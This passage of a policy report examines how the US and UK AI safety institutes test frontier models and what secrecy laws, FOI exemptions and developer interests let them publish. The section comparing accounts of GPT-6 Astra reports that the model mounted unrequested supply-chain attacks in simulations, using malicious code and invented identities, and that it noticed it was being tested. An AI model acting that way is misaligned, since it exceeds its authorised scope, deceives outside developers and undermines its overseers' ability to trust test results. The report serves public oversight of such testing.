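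This explains much of the table. Nearly all the Chinese models CAISI has reported on were open-weight when it tested them, and most of the missing results are for models that only a developer could have supplied. But developers evidently allow some publication despite confidentiality, at least when somebody asks and the results suit them or do them little harm. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it published detailed findings on Mythos Preview. CAISI itself published that model's scores.

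CAISI used gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, only as a comparison. It could have downloaded the model and written a full report, as it did for DeepSeek's models, so confidentiality probably doesn't explain this choice either. There may be an innocent reason, such as a small staff with more urgent work.

Politics explains that choice better. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, as CAISI stated when it released the first one. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the same announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI had no matching instruction to publish on American companies, so the choice can be explained without assuming that it privately preferred to criticise Chinese ones.

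CAISI was instructed which models to study, but that doesn't mean it skewed the results. Several of its findings are awkward for Lutnick's message. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It also judged GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. UK AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro provide a partial check. UK AISI found the two models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, and CAISI's estimate of about four months for GLM-5.2 is within that range. If CAISI had been exaggerating China's weakness, its estimate should have been larger than UK AISI's.

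Washington's politics may not explain all of the institutes' reticence. In May 2024 UK AISI withheld the names of five models it had attacked, even though the models were already public and it had used only ordinary requests that any customer could send. It seems to have been protecting its relations with the developers. CAISI has the same reason to be tactful about American companies, but not about Chinese ones.

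## How do the developers' interests shape what the public is told?

A tester that depends on voluntary access has a strong reason to be tactful. If an institute publishes an unwelcome finding, the developer can refuse it access to the next model, and the institute has no legal power to demand it. Even without a threat, staff who know that access could end may soften a sentence or drop a result, and readers won't notice because they never saw the original draft.

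### Who needs whom?

The institute is usually in a weaker position than the developer. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so losing the cooperation of one would severely limit the institute's work. It could announce the refusal, but that might make other developers less willing to cooperate. A developer that refuses loses some expert testing and may get bad press for a while, as several did in 2024, but it can still launch its model on schedule.

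Developers also gain from the tests, which can uncover flaws that other testers miss, as UK AISI's did with GPT-5. A company would rather learn of such a flaw from a government than from an attacker. Government testing also makes a system card more convincing to customers and politicians, and it weakens the case for regulation. A developer that withdrew might push ministers towards compulsory testing, which it would like even less than voluntary testing.

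OpenAI has even campaigned for CAISI, the US institute that tests its models. In June 2026 the company published a policy blueprint that called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Unnamed sources told the Journal that companies including OpenAI had also talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power.

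OpenAI had its own interests in supporting CAISI. National security officials were gaining influence over model testing at the time, and analysts said developers might worry that those officials would judge a model too risky and slow its release. CAISI has no power to slow a release, so OpenAI may have been defending the tester that suited it best. It also had little reason to fear bad publicity from CAISI, which published little about unreleased American models. OpenAI's proposal could still be a good one, since a bigger budget would allow more tests.

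The summer of 2026 provided some evidence on whether an institute loses access if it publishes bad news. On 4 August UK AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute was partly to blame because, according to its *Incident Report*, it had given the models open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The disclosure was still embarrassing for both companies.

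Afterwards, OpenAI included UK AISI's test results when it launched its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, while Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute that month. Anthropic may have been punishing UK AISI, or it may have been following the White House's reported request to hold new models back from British testers, so its refusal is weak evidence of retaliation. OpenAI's cooperation shows that a developer can keep working with the institute after an unwelcome report.

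### When secrecy is legitimate

Developers have at least four respectable reasons to withhold information: it could help an attacker, it concerns an unfixed weakness, it would reveal a trade secret, or it would give away a launch before the company is ready. Most of these come up in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These reasons call for different remedies because some stop applying after a few weeks and others may last for years.

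Some information can stay dangerous indefinitely. To test its biological safeguards, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It did not publish them, but it showed them to "select trusted third parties" for feedback. Delaying publication would not help much, since a workable plan for a biological attack may be just as dangerous in five years. Partial redaction would help, because OpenAI can publish how often the safeguards held, and an expert who has read the scenarios can tell the public whether they are realistic. OpenAI did not name the third parties or publish their opinions.

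Unfixed weaknesses are different because somebody will usually fix them. OpenAI's security experts had Astra look for flaws in a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, and it found previously unknown ones in both. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names because some systems might still be vulnerable. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and it justifies a delay. OpenAI could name the products once users have installed the fixes, but it did not set a date.

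Developers' concern about release timing is the easiest to address. If an institute published its findings before a launch, competitors would learn that a new model was coming and what it could do. The institute can avoid this by waiting until the model is on sale, as UK AISI and CAISI did with their joint reports in 2024. Those reports came out within a few weeks of launch, so commercial timing cannot explain why an institute stays silent for much longer.

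Trade secrets mostly concern how a company builds its models. OpenAI said little about Astra's training data except that it was diverse and that the company had filtered it, partly to reduce personal information. Trade secret law may restrict what a government can say about such details, but a developer can often publish a finding without revealing the secret. For example, OpenAI tested how well Astra could write software for OpenAI's own hardware. It explained the purpose of the test and reported that Astra performed strongly, but did not describe the hardware. Similarly, readers can judge whether a safeguard works from its failure rate, without knowing its design.

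The most important document that OpenAI withheld is its internal Safeguards Report, which the system card only summarizes. OpenAI said the full report includes details "not suitable for public disclosure (such as information potentially useful to attackers)". That is only an example, so OpenAI may have had other reasons that it did not list. Its leaders relied on the full report when they decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch, so readers cannot see all the evidence behind that decision.

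This would be a good subject for an attestation. UK AISI could compare the report with the summary and tell the public whether the summary is fair, without repeating anything dangerous. OpenAI did not mention any such check in the card.

### What system cards reveal about government tests

Readers of a system card need to know which institute tested the model, what it found, whether it approved the developer's account of its work, and whether it tested the version that went on sale. OpenAI has become much better at reporting the institutes' findings. Its o1 card gave none, whereas the Astra card has two passages on UK AISI's work, with numbers and some unflattering conclusions.

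OpenAI did not mention CAISI in its account of Astra's testing. Before the launch, OpenAI had promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model, so CAISI may have taken part without public credit. The omission could also mean CAISI did not test Astra.

The card also doesn't say that UK AISI approved the wording, so readers have to guess whether the institute had a say in it. It probably did, because several caveats are ones a tester would want more than a developer would. For example, OpenAI reported that UK AISI "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model" and that the institute's testers had run short of time.

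OpenAI did not identify the version of Astra that UK AISI tested either, but it was more precise about the versions it gave two private testers. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a "near-final, representative version" for three days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received several versions, including one without the usual refusals.

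A developer can limit what a tester finds without changing the tester's report. UK AISI tested some of the skills Astra would need to hide bad behaviour from the people and software that monitor it, but could not complete tests involving longer tasks, so it did not learn whether Astra can evade monitors in practice. OpenAI's system also failed to supply up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning in long simulated hacking tasks. Apollo compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. These gaps may all have innocent technical causes, but they affected what the testers could tell the public.

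Google's documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 was much worse. Google released the model in March as an "experimental" version and published no model card, its equivalent of a system card, for about three weeks. The first card contained little about safety. A fuller document in late April mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to report on its safety tests and explain whether governments had taken part.

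In reply, Google told TIME that it was meeting its commitments and that UK AISI had been among the model's testers, but that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release. This weakened Google's case in one respect, because the institute had no chance to find a problem before the public started using the model. The reply came five months after the release, from a spokesperson answering a journalist. On the scale of disclosure it reaches only step 1, which is disclosing that a test took place.

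### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra allows a closer comparison, because both OpenAI and UK AISI published accounts of the model's behaviour. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven points that the company considered most important for readers to know. One was that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to act as its developer and users intend. OpenAI added that Astra was better at "staying within its authorized scope", or doing only what it has permission to do.

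The overview does not mention UK AISI's tests, which pointed in the other direction, but OpenAI described them in the longer system card. They seem to have been there from the start, since the card's list of later changes does not include them. By 8 September, the software security company Socket had also written about them in a post titled *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

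UK AISI designed the test after real incidents in which AI models attacked open-source software projects unrelated to their tasks. In the simulation, the model faces a difficult hacking challenge on which earlier attempts have failed. It also appears to have internet access that somebody left on by accident. Other AI models simulate the network and everything on it, so the tested model cannot harm a real system. The testers observe whether it keeps to the challenge or attacks outsiders.

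Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to open-source projects as if it were a helpful contribution. It invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and in some cases it made harmless contributions first to win their trust. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 of 500 runs.

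Astra's written reasoning makes the result harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. UK AISI examined a set of runs that were especially likely to cause trouble and found that the model had considered the limits of its task in all of them, but often broke those limits anyway. It usually tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and in some of those cases it had recognised that the replies were automated.

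Reassuringly, UK AISI also reported that Astra never sabotaged AI safety research in a simulated AI company and very rarely refused to help with that research.

On 28 September, UK AISI published its own post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. Its one-sentence summary was that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that Astra completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

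| | OpenAI's overview | OpenAI's system card | UK AISI's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 September | 3 September, with later revisions | 28 September |
| Unrequested attacks | Not mentioned | Described in the section on alignment | Announced in the title |
| How often Astra attacked | Not given | 12% of runs; 0.4% with clearer instructions | 29.2% of runs |
| How often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked | Not given | Not given | 6.3% of runs |

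The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different versions of the test. A small change to the instructions cut the rate from 12% to almost zero, so a different mix of tasks or snapshot of the model could easily raise it. Neither number is an estimate of how often Astra would attack somebody in ordinary use, because UK AISI chose a situation that was likely to lead to an attack, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off.

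The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters more than either rate. In the system card, OpenAI compared the two models on several of UK AISI's other tests, reporting, for example, that Astra followed instructions about how to word its private reasoning in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. But OpenAI gave no figure for Sol on the supply-chain test. Readers of the card could tell from the start that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but not that it did so over four times as often as the model it replaced.

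OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. In one, it gave each model some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI also ran simulations in which both models continued more than 54,000 pieces of real coding work by its employees. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. UK AISI could not have produced that result, because it has no access to OpenAI's internal work.

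Both sets of results may be right. OpenAI penalised unauthorised actions when it trained Astra, and that training may have worked for planted targets near the task but not for strangers' projects on the internet. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol. If UK AISI counted only completed attacks, part of the increase may come from Astra completing attacks that Sol would have tried and failed to complete.

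Astra's ability to recognise tests casts doubt on both OpenAI's and UK AISI's results. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI's results are too flattering if Astra behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, and UK AISI's are too harsh if Astra attacks only when it has worked out that the victims are not real. UK AISI raised the second possibility itself and was running more experiments to resolve it. It also pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model's belief that nobody will get hurt is therefore not much protection, because the belief may be wrong.

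The public uses Astra with more safeguards than UK AISI's testers faced. OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation. It acknowledged that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene too late. OpenAI had named malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as the two dangers that its safeguards needed to cover. UK AISI's finding was therefore directly relevant to the decision to release Astra, and OpenAI could reasonably have included it among the seven points in its overview.

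OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result in its own system card, since no law required it to accept UK AISI's test. On 9 September it also revised the card to warn that a lack of failures in its tests does not prove the model reliable elsewhere. But OpenAI wrote the summary that most people would read, and included only its own, more favourable results on whether Astra stays within its limits.

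OpenAI may not have been responsible for the missing figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI might not have finished testing the older model by the launch, or might have wanted to publish the comparison itself. Readers still waited 25 days for the figure, and they got it because UK AISI was free to publish in its own name.

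## Which laws and agreements restrict what the institutes can publish?

Some laws forbid officials to disclose certain information, so neither institute is free to publish everything it learns. Freedom-of-information exemptions, by contrast, let a government refuse a request for a document but usually leave it free to publish that document. An institute that cites an exemption may therefore be withholding information it could legally publish.

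### American secrecy law

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. It covers trade secrets, processes, operations and some financial data that the employee learned about at work. This is broad enough to include much of what developers show CAISI, such as the design of a filter or a list of its known weaknesses. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be fired.

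The Trade Secrets Act applies even if the developer and the government have no binding contract. A CAISI employee who reveals a developer's secrets could go to prison, even though the developer can withdraw from its memorandum with CAISI without penalty. Prosecutions are rare, and a civil case is more likely. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under the Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's information. A developer could seek such a review to try to stop CAISI from releasing a report.

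Other criminal laws protect classified information. A developer's consent makes no difference to those, although the government can declassify what it has classified.

### What Americans can demand to see

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for AI testing:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
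- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a person or company.
- Exemption 5 covers internal communications that the government could keep from an opponent in court, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision.

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency that withholds part of a record must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the rest. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* that the Act's exemptions do not themselves prohibit disclosure.

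The leading case on Exemption 4 began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from food stamps. Courts had long required agencies to show that releasing such information would probably cause a company substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether information qualifies without that promise.

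The ruling may have changed less for AI developers than for other companies, because developers volunteer everything they give CAISI. The federal appeals court in Washington had already held in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not normally release it.

A 2016 amendment to FOIA also restores part of the harm requirement, though it came too late to apply to the newspaper's request. To withhold information, agencies must now generally foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

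These cases leave open whether Exemption 4 covers CAISI's own test results. Courts have generally held that information an agency's own staff produced was not "obtained" from a company. CAISI's staff produce its scores, but a score also reveals something about a model that the developer shared in confidence, so a court could decide either way.

FOIA also has no general exemption for information that would be dangerous to release. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to release maps showing how far an explosion at one of its weapons depots might reach. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy had used did not cover the maps, but pointed to others that might, including the one for classified information. If CAISI's staff devised a jailbreak and nobody had classified it, CAISI would probably have to argue that it revealed the developer's confidential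 safeguards in order to withhold it.

### Are CAISI's agreements cooperative research agreements?

Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The law on these agreements, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, would give CAISI stronger grounds for secrecy. It forbids the government to disclose confidential commercial information obtained from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect, for up to five years, any results of the joint research that would be confidential if they had come from the partner.

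The second provision could cover CAISI's own scores, which Exemption 4 may not cover. Courts have accepted the statute as a basis for withholding records under Exemption 3. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) cites two cases, one involving the National Institutes of Health and one involving the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

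CAISI's agreements with developers are probably not cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). NIST described the first two as memoranda of understanding, and a spokesperson used the same term for the renegotiated versions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST called the three later deals simply "agreements".

CAISI has CRADAs with other partners. FedScoop reported one with Scale AI to develop benchmarks, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes another, with a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation. NIST is therefore willing to use the term in public when it applies.

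This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the texts are unpublished and a court would look at what an agreement does as well as what the parties call it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. That means the agreements did not require CAISI to publish, but it doesn't show that they prohibited publication.

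### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

A current lawsuit shows how the Trump administration uses these exemptions. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, is seeking the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models before release. On 7 August 2026 it sent requests for the framework to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It sent none to NIST, so the case does not directly concern CAISI's reports.

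Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the participating companies and the legal authority for it. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where government and industry share information on software vulnerabilities. FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but Protect Democracy asked for a faster response, citing the public's urgent need for the information. ONCD replied on 17 August without agreeing to speed up the request or giving a date, and Protect Democracy appealed the next day, according to a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026).

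Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, arguing in its *Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because developers released new models so often and each release might bring new decisions under rules the public could not see. It also cited OpenAI's hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators had published detailed reports on the incident within about six weeks, but outside researchers could not learn whether the government's framework tested for that kind of failure.

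On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint status report to the court. It still wanted the framework, the legal authority and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. It dropped its request for every record identifying participating companies, but asked for documents naming the framework's "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model before its public release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September but that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

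On 30 October, 12 weeks after the original request, ONCD replied for all four agencies and withheld every page it had found. It did supply a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The table is based on *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account by the small news site Bot Mutiny.

| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
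|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The claim covering the draft executive order is the easiest to defend, because the draft predates the President's decision and discusses legal authority. But the government offered the draft as the record covering the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the government has no later record, it may have launched both without writing down a final legal justification.

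Exemption 1 is harder to reconcile with what an unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August. The official implied that the framework was unclassified, but added that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been wrong, or somebody may have classified the framework later, which US rules allow under certain conditions. ONCD warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security". The usual thresholds for classification are "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage", so the phrase does not show the framework's classification level. A judge would probably want to know who classified it and when.

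For Exemption 3, ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences against them. A policy document written by officials does not obviously qualify. The 2015 law is not on the Justice Department's list of statutes that courts have accepted, but the list omits statutes that no court has considered.

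Exemption 5 is also a doubtful basis for withholding the finished framework. Protect Democracy alleges that officials had already shared it with selected companies, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) the Supreme Court held that communications with outside parties pursuing their own interests do not count as internal. The government may still win on this point because it also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents.

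Exemption 4 more plausibly covers the trusted-partner messages. ONCD said it had derived the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists, which businesses normally keep private. That could justify blacking out the names, but ONCD also claimed it could not separate any releasable passage from 46 pages of messages. Greetings, dates and standard instructions would seem separable. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

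Despite this total refusal, the index confirmed the framework's title, date and length. It also showed that the government had written to AI companies about trusted partners 28 times in 12 weeks. Protect Democracy had to sue to get this information.

### British secrecy law

British officials owe a duty of confidence to people who give them secrets. Judges developed this rule, and its classic statement is in *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)* (1969). For a claim to succeed, the information must be confidential in nature, its owner must have shared it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret, and someone must have used or disclosed it without permission, normally to the owner's detriment. The duty doesn't require a contract, so a developer that shows UK AISI its filters under a non-binding memorandum can still sue if officials reveal how the filters work.

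The duty has limits, because a court can allow disclosure in the public interest. In *London Regional Transport v Mayor of London* (2001), the Court of Appeal allowed publication of a consultants' report on plans for the London Underground, despite confidentiality agreements. The published version omitted the commercially sensitive passages. A court might face a similar choice over a report on a dangerous AI model.

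The Official Secrets Act 1989, a criminal law with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, applies to UK AISI's staff because they are civil servants. It forbids them to make unauthorised, damaging disclosures of information about subjects such as defence and international relations, including confidential information from another government. Intelligence staff, and others whom ministers formally notify, can commit an offence by disclosing information about security or intelligence work even without proof of damage. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords confirmed that a person charged with disclosing security and intelligence information has no public-interest defence.

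The Act's main effect is to stop employees from revealing sensitive findings that the institute has decided to withhold. It does not prevent the institute from publishing, since a disclosure that an official makes as part of their duties is lawful. It also does not make it an offence to leak an ordinary commercial secret.

### What Britons can demand to see

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a request for UK AISI's records goes to its parent department. Some exemptions are absolute, so the department can refuse without weighing the public interest. For the others, it must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

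| Section | Information it covers | Public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from, or about, listed security bodies such as the intelligence agency GCHQ | No: absolute |
| 24 | Other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Information whose release would harm international relations, or that another state gave in confidence | Yes |
| 41 | Information obtained from someone else, if its release would be an actionable breach of confidence | No: absolute |
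| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41 is an absolute exemption, but the public interest still matters indirectly, though the person seeking disclosure starts at a disadvantage. The department must ask whether a court would find a breach of confidence, and a court would consider whether the public interest justified disclosure.

Section 23 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets the Cabinet Office refuse to release anything supplied by GCHQ, however harmless it is. This includes material from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and has worked with UK AISI on safeguards.

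British tribunals do not appear to have ruled on a request for UK AISI's reports or its agreements with developers. For the agreements, the best guide may be *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), in which the council had refused to release its airport deal with Ryanair. The tribunal held that section 41 did not apply, because a contract the two sides had negotiated was not information the council had "obtained" from Ryanair. By the same reasoning, the Cabinet Office would probably need to defend the secrecy of UK AISI's agreements under section 43 or another exemption with a public-interest test. It could still black out technical details that a developer had supplied.

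### One request to each government

Suppose a citizen asks both governments for their reports on an unreleased model that a developer has shared with both institutes. Each report includes the testers' scores, the developer's description of its safeguards, a working jailbreak, advice to officials and material from the other government.

In the US, the request goes to NIST. If an exemption covers even the existence of the test, NIST can refuse to confirm or deny that it has a report. Otherwise it must search for the report and usually ask the developer whether it objects to disclosure. Before launch, the developer almost certainly would object. NIST then considers each part of the report and should release whatever it can separate from the exempt material.

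If NIST refuses, the citizen can appeal within the Commerce Department and then sue in federal court. The judge considers the refusal afresh, with the burden of proof on the government, and can read the report in private. But judges usually give officials considerable leeway on national security. A lawsuit also takes time and money, as Protect Democracy's experience shows.

In Britain, the Cabinet Office normally has 20 working days to respond, but it can take longer to weigh the public interest. It can also refuse to confirm that a report exists if confirming it would reveal exempt information. Such a refusal would have been hard to justify for Gemini 4 Argon, because Narayan had announced the test himself. If the citizen objects to a refusal, the department reviews its decision. The citizen can then complain for free to the independent information regulator and, if necessary, go on to a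 tribunal. A minister can certify that national security requires secrecy, and the tribunal can overturn that certificate only on limited grounds.

| Part of the report | Likely American grounds for refusal | Likely British grounds | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, date and length | Exemption 1, if the test itself is secret | Section 24, in the same case | Fairly good |
| The institute's own scores | Exemption 1 if classified; perhaps 4 | Section 43; exemptions for research or future publication | Poor before launch, better afterwards |
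| The developer's account of its safeguards | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 | Very poor |
| A working jailbreak | Exemption 1 if classified; perhaps 4 | Section 24; exemptions for crime prevention and safety | Very poor |
| Advice to officials | Exemption 5 | Exemptions for policy and the conduct of public affairs | Poor, though some facts may be separable |
| Material from the other government | Exemption 1 if classified | Section 27 | Poor |

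In Britain, the scores are probably not information "obtained" from the developer, so the Cabinet Office would most likely have to weigh the public interest for and against releasing them. Its strongest argument for withholding them would be that release could lead developers to end the access they voluntarily give UK AISI. Under a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, it can also combine the public interests behind several exemptions when weighing them against disclosure.

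After the launch, the case for secrecy would be weaker, especially because UK AISI has published scores for other released models. By then, the citizen might do better to make a new request than to continue the old appeal. But new models come out every few months, so even a successful request may produce a report on a model that few people still use.

### What a developer's consent can change

Both institutes can publish information without waiting for a member of the public to request it. The US Trade Secrets Act and the UK duty of confidence protect a developer's information from unauthorised disclosure, so an institute can normally publish it if the developer agrees. Publishing classified material or another government's secrets also requires approval from the government concerned.

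An institute could probably publish some general facts about its work without a developer's consent, such as how many unreleased models it tested in a year, how long it had to test each one, and whether its agreements let developers veto its reports. These facts reveal no company's technology, though an agreement might restrict them. American officials can also publish their own advice, because Exemption 5 lets them withhold it but does not require them to.

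The rules make it easier for an institute to attest that the public summary of a secret report is fair than that it is misleading. A developer will probably be glad to permit a favorable verdict but is much less likely to permit an unfavorable one. An unfavorable verdict would also reveal something about the secret report, so an official who published one without permission would take a greater legal risk than one who called the summary fair. A developer could solve this by agreeing, before the institute reads the report, to let the institute publish either verdict. Because the agreements are secret, the public does not know whether any developer has done so.

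## Why did the US institute stop publishing in 2026?

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The administration does not appear to have publicly confirmed or explained the instruction. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order that gave security agencies the leading role in testing how well new models can hack. CAISI also lost one director that spring and another in July.

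The table shows which parts of the story officials put on record and which rest on unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House makes CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, resign after four days | Press reports; unnamed officials for the motive |
| 5 May | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Official announcement |
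| Later in May | White House officials tell CAISI to take the announcement down | Unnamed sources |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Official text |
| By 9 June | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed sources |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | Official report |
| 20 July | The next director, Chris Fall, resigns | Commerce Department spokesperson |
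| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 | Official report |
| 3 August | The White House says its testing framework is final but does not release it | White House official |
| 13 August | A senior House Democrat asks why CAISI stopped publishing | Published letter |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Trump's own statement |
| October | CAISI is using its new name, CAISSI | Public use by its partner Scale AI |
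| 8 November | AP reports that CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### Two directors in three months

Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

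Burns had a possible conflict of interest because he came from one developer and, as director, would oversee tests of its competitors. But he had reduced that conflict by giving up his shares, and some officials told the Wall Street Journal that they attributed his removal to the feud.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He left after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said the post had been interim from the start. Some in Congress later described Fall as another victim of the White House, but the public evidence for that is much weaker than for Burns.

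Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became CAISI's acting director. NIST had announced his confirmation as its head only two weeks earlier. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

### What Executive Order 14409 created

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with cyber security. One section sets up a process for examining advanced models before release, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It works as follows:

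1. Officials develop classified benchmarks to measure how well models can hack. They also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
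3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Partners receive the model early, partly to help them protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power networks.

The 30 days come before the partners get access, and the public may have to wait longer. If a developer planned to give its model to a bank on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the bank's access and the public launch.

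Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence. But they may feel pressure to volunteer. According to MeriTalk, by early August the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and a developer that wants to avoid similar treatment has good reason to take part.

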